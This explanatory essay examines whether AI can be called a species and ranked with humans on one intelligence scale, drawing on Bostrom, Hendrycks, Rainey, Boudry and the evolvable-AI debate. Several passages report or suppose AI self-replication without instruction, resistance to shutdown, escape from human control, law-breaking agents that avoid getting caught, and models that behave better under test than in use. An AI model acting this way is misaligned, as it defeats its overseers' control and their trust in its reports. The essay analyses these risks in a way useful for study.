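# Comparing AI to biological species, and whether humans and AI fit on one scale of intelligence

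## What is claimed when AI is called a species or placed on a scale with humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do with their minds, such as conversation, planning, mathematics and recognizing objects. Since the 1960s, writers have asked how such systems compare with us, and two comparisons have become common. One treats an AI system, or AI as a whole, as if it were a new biological species on Earth alongside ours. The other puts humans and machines on one scale of intelligence, on which machines start low, climb, and may one day pass us. Popular accounts often combine the two in a drawing of a line with a mouse near one end, then a chimpanzee, then a human, and future AI far to the right.

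Calling AI a species and placing it on a scale with humans are separate claims. The species comparison is the claim that people can usefully reason about AI as if it were a species. The single scale is the claim that any two intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, by one quantity of intelligence. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

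### Terms from biology

Biologists usually define an animal species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another and not with members of other groups. Bacteria do not mate, so biologists use several other definitions for them. A species' niche is the conditions, resources and relations with other organisms under which it can persist. The koala's niche, for example, includes a supply of eucalyptus leaves. An adaptation is a trait that selection has shaped because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce, such as the koala's unusually long gut, which helps it digest those leaves. The red colour of the koala's blood is not an adaptation, because it is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen.

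AI systems do not breed, so hardly anyone can mean the species comparison literally. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the TED conference in 2024 that people should start to think of AI systems as "a new kind of digital species". Quartz reported that he gave the need to contain the technology as a reason. Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* presents the phrase as a metaphor. A metaphor cannot be false in the way a classification can, but people can draw false inferences from it. Species spread, compete and drive one another out, but they also settle into different niches and live side by side for millions of years. Anyone who uses the comparison has to say which of these facts carries over to AI and why.

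### Terms from mathematics and computing

A ranking is a total order if one of any two items is always at least as high as the other. It must also be consistent, so that if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. In a partial order, some pairs are unranked because each item is better than the other in some respect.

Suppose three systems take two tests, one in arithmetic and one in conversation, each marked out of ten. System A gets 7 and 5, B gets 5 and 3, and C gets 4 and 9. A beats B on both tests, so any sensible ranking will put A above B. A is said to dominate B, which means it is at least as good on every ability considered and better on at least one. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so dominance alone can't order them. A total order, which ranks every pair, requires combining the two marks into one number using a weighting,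 a choice of how much each test counts. With equal weights, C ranks above A, averaging 6.5 to A's 6, but if arithmetic counts three times as much as conversation, A ranks above C, with 6.5 to C's 5.25.

So anyone who believes in a single scale has to explain where the weights come from, or why they make little difference. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked "at least roughly and approximately" from less to more intelligent. A rough ranking can leave near-ties undecided, but pairs like A and C are harder to accommodate, especially when the differences are large and run in opposite directions.

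A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. By predicting repeatedly, it can hold a conversation or write computer code. ChatGPT runs on language models. Narrow AI means a system that does one task or a small range of tasks, though it may do them extremely well. The usual example is a chess program.

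Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In a 2025 statement quoted by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Google DeepMind described it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Others mean a single system that could do all economically valuable work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that the idea has no essential tie to humans, and that people in the field talk about human-level AGI because it gives them a more concrete target. The term "human-level" is also ambiguous. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, points out that it may mean a machine that does a task as well as a person at any price, or one that does it as well for what a person would charge, and that the two would have very different consequences for society.

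Superintelligence, in the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

### Four combinations

With two claims to accept or reject there are four possible positions, and people hold all of them.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) accepts both comparisons. He expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than humans, and fears that humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth (the inverted commas are his). In the conclusion, he defines "much more intelligent" as much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world.

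A person can also compare AI to a species without placing it on a scale of intelligence. The online essay *Are AIs like animals?* starts from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likened the training of GPT-4, a language model, to the training of a dog. It then treats AI systems as animals of "indeterminate intelligence" and draws ideas from the relations between intelligent species in nature. This does not require ranking GPT-4 above or below the dog. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and argues from the evolution of species that there is no ladder of intelligence.

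Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken as if he accepts that AI can be placed on a scale with humans but not that it is a species. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool*, in International Business Times UK, reports him as saying that AI is a tool and not a "creature". Elsewhere he said that AI gains about one standard deviation of IQ every year, or 15 points on the usual tests, though he called this "not scientifically accurate", according to Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*. Even if the figure isn't exact, a yearly gain in points makes sense only if there is a scale to measure it on.

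In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They regard it as a tool, in the same broad class as electricity and the internet. They also consider intelligence ill-defined, especially as a comparison between species, and impossible to measure on one dimension.

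### The single scale as its users describe it

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage later writers quote most, he defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people are capable of. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could presumably do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough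 to tell us how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this proviso, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good thought that computers and people differed in more than amount. In *All quotes from Irving John Good*, a selection on the website organism.earth, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination. This is the case of A and C again. His definition avoids the difficulty by using the word "all". A machine that beats every person at all intellectual activities dominates them, and we can establish dominance without weighting the activities. His intelligence explosion does need a scale, because some quantity must grow if machine intelligence is to leave ours far behind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about graphs of exponential progress, which need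 an ordering of intelligence on the vertical axis. Strictly, such graphs need more than an ordering, which shows only which of two systems is higher. "Far behind" and "exponential" also require the distances between systems to be meaningful.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel reconstruct it, describes AI rising along a scale of intelligence in stages. The first stage consists of narrow systems. Calculators beat us at arithmetic and chess programs beat us at chess, much as bats beat us at interpreting sonar, yet Bostrom placed the best AI of 2014 far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Later, a machine roughly matches that baseline. Its capabilities keep growing until they match those of all humanity combined. If they continue to grow, the machine reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, far above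 that level.

"Any reasonable metric" is in effect an answer to the problem of weights, because nobody has to choose between weightings if every sensible one gives the same result. That was easy to claim for the AI of 2014, but it is harder to claim for a system that is far ahead of people on some tasks and behind them on others. Much of the present dispute is about whether the answer still holds for such a system.

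Bostrom presented the path to a general audience in a 2015 TED talk. In Amara's transcript, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, then many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and after that a "village idiot", but passes the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. This is a claim about distances as well as order. Bostrom treats the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one, which looks wide to us, as tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and either of them.

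None of this requires Bostrom to think that intelligence is one simple thing. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, uses "intelligence" to mean a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. A defender of the single scale can accept that there are many abilities and still maintain that a rough overall ranking is possible.

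### The argument against "above" and "below"

The opposing view comes in many versions. Most of them follow something like this course:

1. An AI system is not a human being.
2. The abilities of any system fit the circumstances in which it arose and in which it operates.
3. So we should judge an AI system by how it functions in its own circumstances, and not by how it would do in ours.
4. So it is misleading to call an AI system "above" or "below" human level.

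Nobody disputes premise 1. The support for premise 2 comes mostly from biology, where writers compare, for instance, cyanobacteria with elephants and ask which is the better organism. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam describe how some California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent, which people find clever. The same squirrel freezes in front of a car, which people find stupid. But freezing is an old and effective way to escape the notice of predators that react to movement, and it suits the squirrel's usual circumstances, which do not include roads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend the point to machines, arguing that calling a server incompetent after putting it in the desert without power would be like a dolphin blaming us for how poorly we manage in the sea.

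The argument is open to two objections. First, selection fitted the squirrel to its surroundings, while engineers fit a language model to its tasks by training it, largely on human writing and for use in human work. If those are the model's circumstances, premise 3 may lead back to the comparison with people, since a human lawyer or programmer works in the same circumstances and on the same tasks. Second, the step from 3 to 4 can be doubted, because good reasons to look at each system on its own terms do not, taken alone, rule out a common measure. A zoologist who thinks an elephant should be judged as an elephant can still weigh it and find it heavier than a mouse.

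How serious this second doubt is depends on how strongly one reads "misleading". On a mild reading, a ranking exists but hides too much to be useful. Desmond and Haslam favor the stronger reading. They see intelligence as a label people have given to a collection of separate traits that helped our ancestors thrive, with no single thing in nature for a scale to measure.

The argument also relies on a form of the species comparison, since its defenders want us to treat AI as a biologist treats an unfamiliar organism. They use the comparison to argue against a single scale, citing the variety among animals. Ngo combines the comparison with a single scale, citing the fact that one species controls the world more than the others do.

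### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Many warnings that AI could end human life, or human control over the future, start from one of these claims. The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that our fate would depend on machines in the way that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, makes the shorter argument that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, though he says the reasoning is far from airtight. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be a species, but it does assume that intelligence can grow explosively.

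Reassurances use the same materials. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls the takeover by a superhuman AI a myth, and his leading reason is that intelligence has no single dimension along which a machine could overtake us. The species comparison can comfort as well as alarm. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* recalls that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved, and that some found new places to live in the guts of animals, and it hopes for a future with a niche for humans too. (Whether people would be content with the position of a gut bacterium is another matter.)

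An error about either of these two claims could make people too frightened or too calm, but the danger itself does not necessarily depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept neither claim, restate the worry in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay without the word "intelligence". In their version, AI systems gain more power to change their surroundings as they become more capable, and with enough power they escape human control. They write that it is irrelevant to this worry whether the systems are humanlike or superhuman. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people and institutions can prevent greater capability from giving AI systems greater power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent this, and they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even very powerful systems do not act against human interests.

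## In what respects does an AI system resemble a biological species?

To compare AI to a species, people first have to say what the species would be, and there are at least four candidates. The smallest is a running copy, which is the program as it works through one conversation or task. The next is the model itself. All its running copies use the same weights, the very long list of numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. The third is a family of one developer's successive models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Some people instead mean AI as a whole, which includes chess programs and spam filters as well as language models.

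| Candidate | How it multiplies | How it ends | Nearest thing in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy | An operator starts another | The task finishes, or someone stops it | An organism that leaves no offspring |
| A set of weights | Someone copies the file | Someone deletes every copy | A genome |
| A family of models | A developer builds the next version | The developer abandons the line | A breed |
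| AI as a whole | People build more systems of more kinds | People give up the technology | A loose group, such as flying animals |

Claims about AI as a species are often true of one candidate, such as running copies of a model, but false of another, such as families of models. Running copies can multiply faster than any animal, since an operator can start thousands of them in minutes. But these copies have identical weights and usually leave nothing behind when they stop, so copying doesn't change what later models are like. Families of models do change, but each generation takes months and the work of many engineers. Combining the speed of copying with the changes between generations would wrongly suggest that AI evolves in minutes.

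The comparison with a species is weakest for AI as a whole. Bats, birds and insects all fly, but they evolved flight separately and have no common interests as fliers. Chess programs and spam filters are grouped together as AI in much the same way.

Companies also run agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as running code or sending email. An agent's behavior depends on both its weights and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. So a population of agents can evolve through changes to their prompts, even if their weights stay the same.

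### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. None of these conditions refers to genes or even life. Hendrycks (2023), director of the research organization Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three. His paper is the best-known attempt to take the species comparison seriously as biology.

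AI systems vary because developers use different designs and training data, and customers adapt the results to their own purposes. Hendrycks expects this variation to continue because an army, a company and a private person want different things from an AI. It differs from variation in nature because engineers mostly try changes they have some reason to think will work, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they will help.

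AI models can inherit traits from earlier models in several ways. A developer can start from existing weights and train them further. A developer who starts afresh will still reuse code, training methods and much of the data. Developers also train models on text written by other models, so a model can pick up habits from one whose weights it does not share. Hendrycks counts all of these as "retention", his word for inheritance. He argues that each generation only has to resemble the one before it, and that this does not require reproduction in the ordinary sense.

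The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) applies a stricter standard in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He describes a kind of AI that shows "persistence without descent" and says that current language models broadly fit the description. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the models have no offspring. He compares this process to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

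Rainey and Hendrycks disagree more about what makes a process Darwinian than about the facts. If resemblance between versions is enough, web browsers evolve too, and Hendrycks uses them as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Calling this evolution is harmless, but it gives us no reason to expect browsers to develop interests of their own.

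The condition about reproduction also holds, in the sense that some models spread and others disappear. People do most of the selecting. Developers keep the versions that score well on benchmarks and that testers like. Customers choose between products, and programmers choose which freely available weights to download. Other AI systems now do some of the grading, but people set the criteria.

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. It can be written as

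change in the average trait = Cov(v, z) + E(v × d)

where z is an individual's value for the trait, v is its number of descendants divided by the population average, and d is the difference between its descendants' trait and its own. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, and E is an average.

Suppose half of a population of AI assistants defer to their users (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). If customers make three copies of each deferential assistant for each copy of the others, v is 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The covariance is then 0.25, and the share of deferential assistants rises from 50% to 75%. If customers instead prefer assistants that act without asking, and copy them in the same ratio, the share of deferential assistants falls to 25%. The equation holds in both cases. Meeting Lewontin's conditions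 therefore shows that selection can change a trait, but the direction of the change depends on what the selectors reward.

The term with d accounts for design. If, in the first case, the developer also retrains every descendant of a non-deferential assistant to defer, this term adds another 0.25 and the share rises immediately to 100%. The term is usually small in animals, because no one edits their young, but in AI it may be the larger of the two.

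### Selection without anyone's intention

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small population that meets Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for errors but one unit for each token of output (a word or piece of a word). The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

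Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were expensive. Where tokens were expensive, output per problem fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The payment rule did not reward low accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps, so a prompt that saves words also produces mistakes. The agents had no access to the payment rule, no memory and no feedback, so they could not have been acting strategically.

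In a control population, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but it may mean that the rewriting itself tends to produce more careful prompts. If so, selection in the token market overcame that tendency.

The experiment is good evidence that selection on prompts works, and that it can damage a trait no one was monitoring. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew to be linked, and no real customer would keep paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Damage that is harder to notice than bad arithmetic would be the real worry.

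### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with little regard for people.

He supports the first premise by arguing that companies and armed forces that hand over more decisions to AI, with fewer checks, will outcompete those that hold back. As people lose control of the details, he argues, the designs that spread best will dominate, whatever their makers intended. He also expects AI systems to design their successors eventually, so that many generations could pass in minutes. That would combine the speed of running copies with the change seen in families of models.

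Hendrycks supports the second premise with an example from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. He then compares two AI agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will usually do better. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that the conditions for it are missing between AIs and humans.

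Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behavior that helps something spread at the expense of others, regardless of motive. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. By that standard, the electronic computers that replaced the human clerks known as "computers" were selfish too. The prediction that selfish AI will spread is therefore less alarming than it sounds, unless the selfishness will include deceiving people and seeking power over them. Hendrycks claims that it will, but that claim needs separate support.

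The example of the two agents has a further problem. An agent that breaks the law to raise its owner's profits is serving its owner. This is bad for the rest of us, and a badly regulated market may well select for it, but it is a case of some people using AI against others. For AIs to win out over humans in general, the trait has to help the AI spread even when its owner doesn't want it to.

The fullest reply comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025). In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they deny that this tells us much, because a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Even ruthless competition between AI companies can favor obedient products if buyers want obedience. They think breeding on a farm is a better model for AI development than evolution in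 the wild.

### Breeding and its failures

People have bred dogs for thousands of years without making them selfish in Hendrycks's sense. People usually kill a dog that attacks a person, or at least keep it from breeding. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats control over reproduction as the mark of domestication, so an animal is domestic if people control its mating and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats are somewhere in between, since most choose their own mates.

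By this test, today's AI is fully domesticated. Some developers use evolutionary methods, producing many variants of a prompt or a model and keeping the best. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people set the benchmarks and control the copying at each stage.

Boudry was answering *Evolvable AI*, a warning published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. This is close to Boudry's distinction between domestic and feral AI. Boudry and Friederich also accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The two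 sides disagree about how close we are to that situation and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a good point about the safety of breeding when they argue, in *Reply to Boudry*, that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, much as breeders used to judge animals by their looks and performance. A rare but catastrophic fault may never show up in the tests. For example, Irish farmers in the early nineteenth century planted a potato called the Lumper because it gave large crops on poor soil. It was also very vulnerable to blight, a trait no one had selected for or against. When blight came in 1845, the result was famine, even though the farmers had complete control over the potato's reproduction.

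There is less evidence about how close we are to the feral case. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured abilities that self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power, and found that newer models perform better than older ones. But a feral population would also have to keep its copies running while people tried to shut them down, and pass on differences that affect which copies survive. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, though they think it makes evolution possible.

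They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when society could collapse, we should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This advice about acting under uncertainty doesn't show whether Boudry's estimate is wrong. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) make the more practical complaint that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

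Their practical advice is closer to Boudry's picture than their argument suggests. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of their home institutions in Hungary, they want human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete", which in Boudry's terms means keeping AI domestic.

### What the differences rule out

AI differs from living things in several ways, and each difference blocks some inferences while leaving others alone.

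Unlike organisms, current AI systems don't maintain themselves. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, contrasts a bacterium, which takes energy from its surroundings to rebuild itself and reproduce, with a virus, which does nothing outside a cell. Current AI systems are closer to the virus, because people supply their electricity and repair their machines. So the fact that every living thing struggles to survive doesn't show that AI will too. Hendrycks makes that argument, but he also argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before it achieves it. This second argument requires only that the system has goals and can plan, whether or not it resembles an organism. Hossaini worries about machines that someone might build to find their own energy and reproduce, which, like zebra mussels, could do great harm with very little intelligence.

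An AI model's weights can be copied exactly. In most animals, even close relatives differ genetically and so have partly different interests. Much of what biologists know about conflict within a species depends on these differences, so it may not apply to a million copies of one model. The copies could cooperate as readily as the cells of a body, or might not care about one another at all. Exact copying also slows evolution. Hendrycks cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation, which is zero among identical copies. But identical copies also have the same faults, as Lumper potatoes did.

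AI also benefits from foresight, because engineers can accept a worse design now for the sake of a better one later, which natural selection can't do. The slow pace of biological evolution is therefore no guide to the pace of AI. Boudry and Friederich find this foresight reassuring because they think people will use it to choose docile systems, while Steels, according to the HUN-REN Centre, finds the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". They can both be right, since faster change helps whoever controls it.

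Traits move freely between lineages of AI systems. A method that one company publishes can appear in its rivals' next models, whereas a koala can't acquire traits from a kangaroo. Bacteria are a better comparison, because they pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is partly how antibiotic resistance spreads. A model's traits can therefore survive after it goes out of use, and a family tree of AI systems would leave out much of what they inherit.

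Finally, the goals of AI systems come from outside. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, traces human motives to a history in which reproduction was the ultimate goal, and contrasts this with the engineered history of AI. In his essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry's short answer is "nothing much". This difference makes it unsafe to assume that AI will care about territory, status or offspring because animals do. But AI may still not have the goals its developers intended, since training can go wrong.

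### Humans and AI as one individual

Some evolutionary biologists ask whether humans and AI could become parts of the same organism, or something like one. Biologists call an event a "major evolutionary transition" when things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as a unit. For example, two microbes merged to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and much later single cells became animals. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing dependence between people and AI might lead to another such transition. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea still speculative.

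To evolve as single units, combinations of human and AI would need to vary, reproduce as combinations, and pass on their traits. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a simple way to meet these conditions, in which children receive AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. The AI would not need to enter anyone's genes, because a firm social rule about who inherits what would be enough.

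In his 2026 paper, Rainey sets out three routes. In the first, persistent AI systems that never reproduce might change which people do well, without forming a joint individual. In the second, AI systems with their own lines of descent might enter partnerships with humans, as the two ancient microbes did with each other. In the third, AI might become something that parents hand on to children, as in the devices example. Rainey places today's language models on the first route.

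Rainey suggests that this could also happen to businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like its parent. Franchise chains already do some of this with a manual. Selection might then favor businesses whose employees comply with the AI.

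The complex cell arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that evolutionary theory does not guarantee humans the position of the nucleus, even though we made the AI.

A practical difficulty is that human generations last decades, while people replace their devices and software every few years. For selection to act on families together with the AI they inherit, something in the AI would have to survive all those replacements and still affect how many children people have. Rainey shows that this is possible in principle, but he offers no evidence that it is happening.

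Rainey's work matters for the choice of unit because all four candidates in the table treat AI as separate from humans. If he is right, the unit that evolves might be a company or a family together with its software.

### When is the comparison useful?

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) distrusts most metaphors for AI, including the comparison to a species. He has no doubt that someone will eventually build an AI that we can think of as an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most powerful AI systems will be like that. A person who calls AI a new species moves from the claim that one such system will exist to the claim that all of them will be like it. Barak also objects that the metaphor suggests a contest of brain sizes, in which AI will treat us as we treat chimpanzees once it has enough parameters.

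Barak prefers claims of the form "this aspect of AI is like X". That is an improvement, but even when the likeness is real, an inference drawn from it may fail. For example, he thinks human learning is a good metaphor for how modern AI learns. Human students do better when they start with easy material, so one might expect AI to benefit greatly from the same treatment, but Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration that it does.

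An inference from an animal to an AI holds only if the feature they share is the one that causes the result. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and an AI may have three times as many parameters as another system. But humans have power over chimpanzees because of abilities such as cooperating in large numbers and building on what earlier generations learned. Having more parameters does not mean that an AI has these abilities.

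The comparison with the Lumper potato works better, and it doesn't depend on the potato being alive. Farmers judged the Lumper by its yield and could not see its weakness, so the weakness spread. Developers who judge a model only by its behavior in tests are in the same position, because they cannot see weaknesses that the tests don't reveal.

Dogs are harder to compare with AI systems. They became safe to live with because breeders could see which ones bit, and because a dog does not hold back from biting when it is being tested. If a model behaved better in tests than in use, its developers would keep it and make more copies.

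## What do cyanobacteria and elephants show about judging a system by its niche?

Someone who compares AI to a species may also argue that we should judge an AI system as biologists judge an organism, by how well it functions in its own niche. Cyanobacteria and elephants are good tests of this argument. Cyanobacteria have no brain, yet they have existed far longer than we have, outnumber us, and have changed the planet more than we have so far. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, and psychologists have sometimes underestimated them by giving them tests that suit apes.

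### How cyanobacteria changed the air

Cyanobacteria live by photosynthesis, using light to build their own food. This requires a source of electrons. Some bacteria take the electrons from dissolved iron, and others from hydrogen or hydrogen sulfide. Cyanobacteria take them from water, which is far more plentiful, and give off oxygen as waste.

Cyanobacteria are extremely common. Biologists estimate that the oceans contain around 10²⁷ cells (a billion billion billion) of one genus, *Prochlorococcus*. Cyanobacteria are also very old. The oldest fossils that look like them date from about 1.9 billion years ago, but *The Archean origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and extant cyanobacterial lineages* estimates their age from the genes of living species and concludes that they were producing oxygen at least 360 million years before it built up in the air.

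Geologists call that build-up the Great Oxidation and usually date it to about 2.4 billion years ago. Estimates of when it began range from 2.45 billion years ago, in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion, in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) reports that atmospheric oxygen rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of today's level to between 1% and 10% of it. The evidence includes grains of pyrite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, in river sands from before the change, and sediments reddened by rusted iron, which are common only afterwards.

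If cyanobacteria had such a good source of electrons, it is puzzling that they took hundreds of millions of years to change the air. Olejarz and colleagues explain the delay with a mathematical model of competition between cyanobacteria and bacteria that use iron. Both kinds need phosphate to grow. While iron is plentiful, the iron users consume the phosphate before they run out of iron, and little is left for cyanobacteria. In the model, cyanobacteria cannot displace the iron users as long as

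f₁ − f₂ > (c + 1)(c − 1)/c

where f₁ is the supply of iron, f₂ is the supply of phosphate and c is the rate at which cyanobacteria reproduce, all in the model's own units. In one of their simulations c is 10 and f₂ is 80. The right-hand side is then 11 × 9/10, or 9.9, so the iron users are safe while the iron supply stays above 89.9. The simulation starts with a supply of 100 and slowly reduces it. Once it falls below the threshold, some phosphate is left over and cyanobacteria spread. Their oxygen then rusts the remaining iron, which starves their rivals further. If other processes remove oxygen slowly enough, the change is sudden, and a moderate recovery in the iron supply does not reverse it.

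Other researchers explain the Great Oxidation by changes in volcanic gases or by the escape of hydrogen into space, and the model can't show which of these mattered most. But it illustrates the niche argument well. In the simulation, cyanobacteria go from scarce to dominant because their surroundings change. The value of c stays the same throughout, so they are no better at anything after the takeover than before it.

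Writers often say that the oxygen caused a mass extinction. They reason that oxygen poisons many organisms that live without it, so a large rise in oxygen must have killed a great many of them. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls it one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. The claim of a mass extinction is plausible but hard to check, because most microbes leave no fossils and nobody can count the species before and after.

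Cyanobacteria transformed the planet and probably killed many other organisms in doing so, but no one knows how many. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* offers some indirect evidence. It compares two communities at a modern sulfur-rich site, and finds far more diversity where there is no oxygen than in the water exposed to it. That suggests oxygen restricts where such microbes can live, but it doesn't show how many kinds died out 2.4 billion years ago. Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes a huge loss of microbial life inferred from Canadian rocks, but that loss happened a few hundred million years later, when oxygen levels fell again.

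### Counting an elephant's neurons

For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut the right half of one African elephant's brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells, and doubled the results. The table compares their figures with human averages, in billions of neurons. The human figure for the cerebellum is the total minus the other parts.

| Part of the brain | Elephant | Human |
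|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 250.7 | about 69 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole brain | 257 | 86 |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but only a third as many in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain involved in much of planning and reasoning. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that this is because of the trunk. It has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit how it bends, so controlling it may take a great deal of processing.

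Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is the simplest explanation of humans' remarkable abilities. Before they counted the elephant's neurons, she had proposed that the best guide to an animal's abilities was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. By that measure, elephants would be far ahead of us. Leaving out the cerebellum may well be right if its extra neurons only serve the trunk. But the main reason for leaving it out is that people already believe humans are cleverer than elephants, so the cortical count can't be independent evidence for that belief.

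The encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, gives a different result again. Humans score between 7 and 8, and the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. Few people who have watched elephants and squirrels would consider them equally intelligent.

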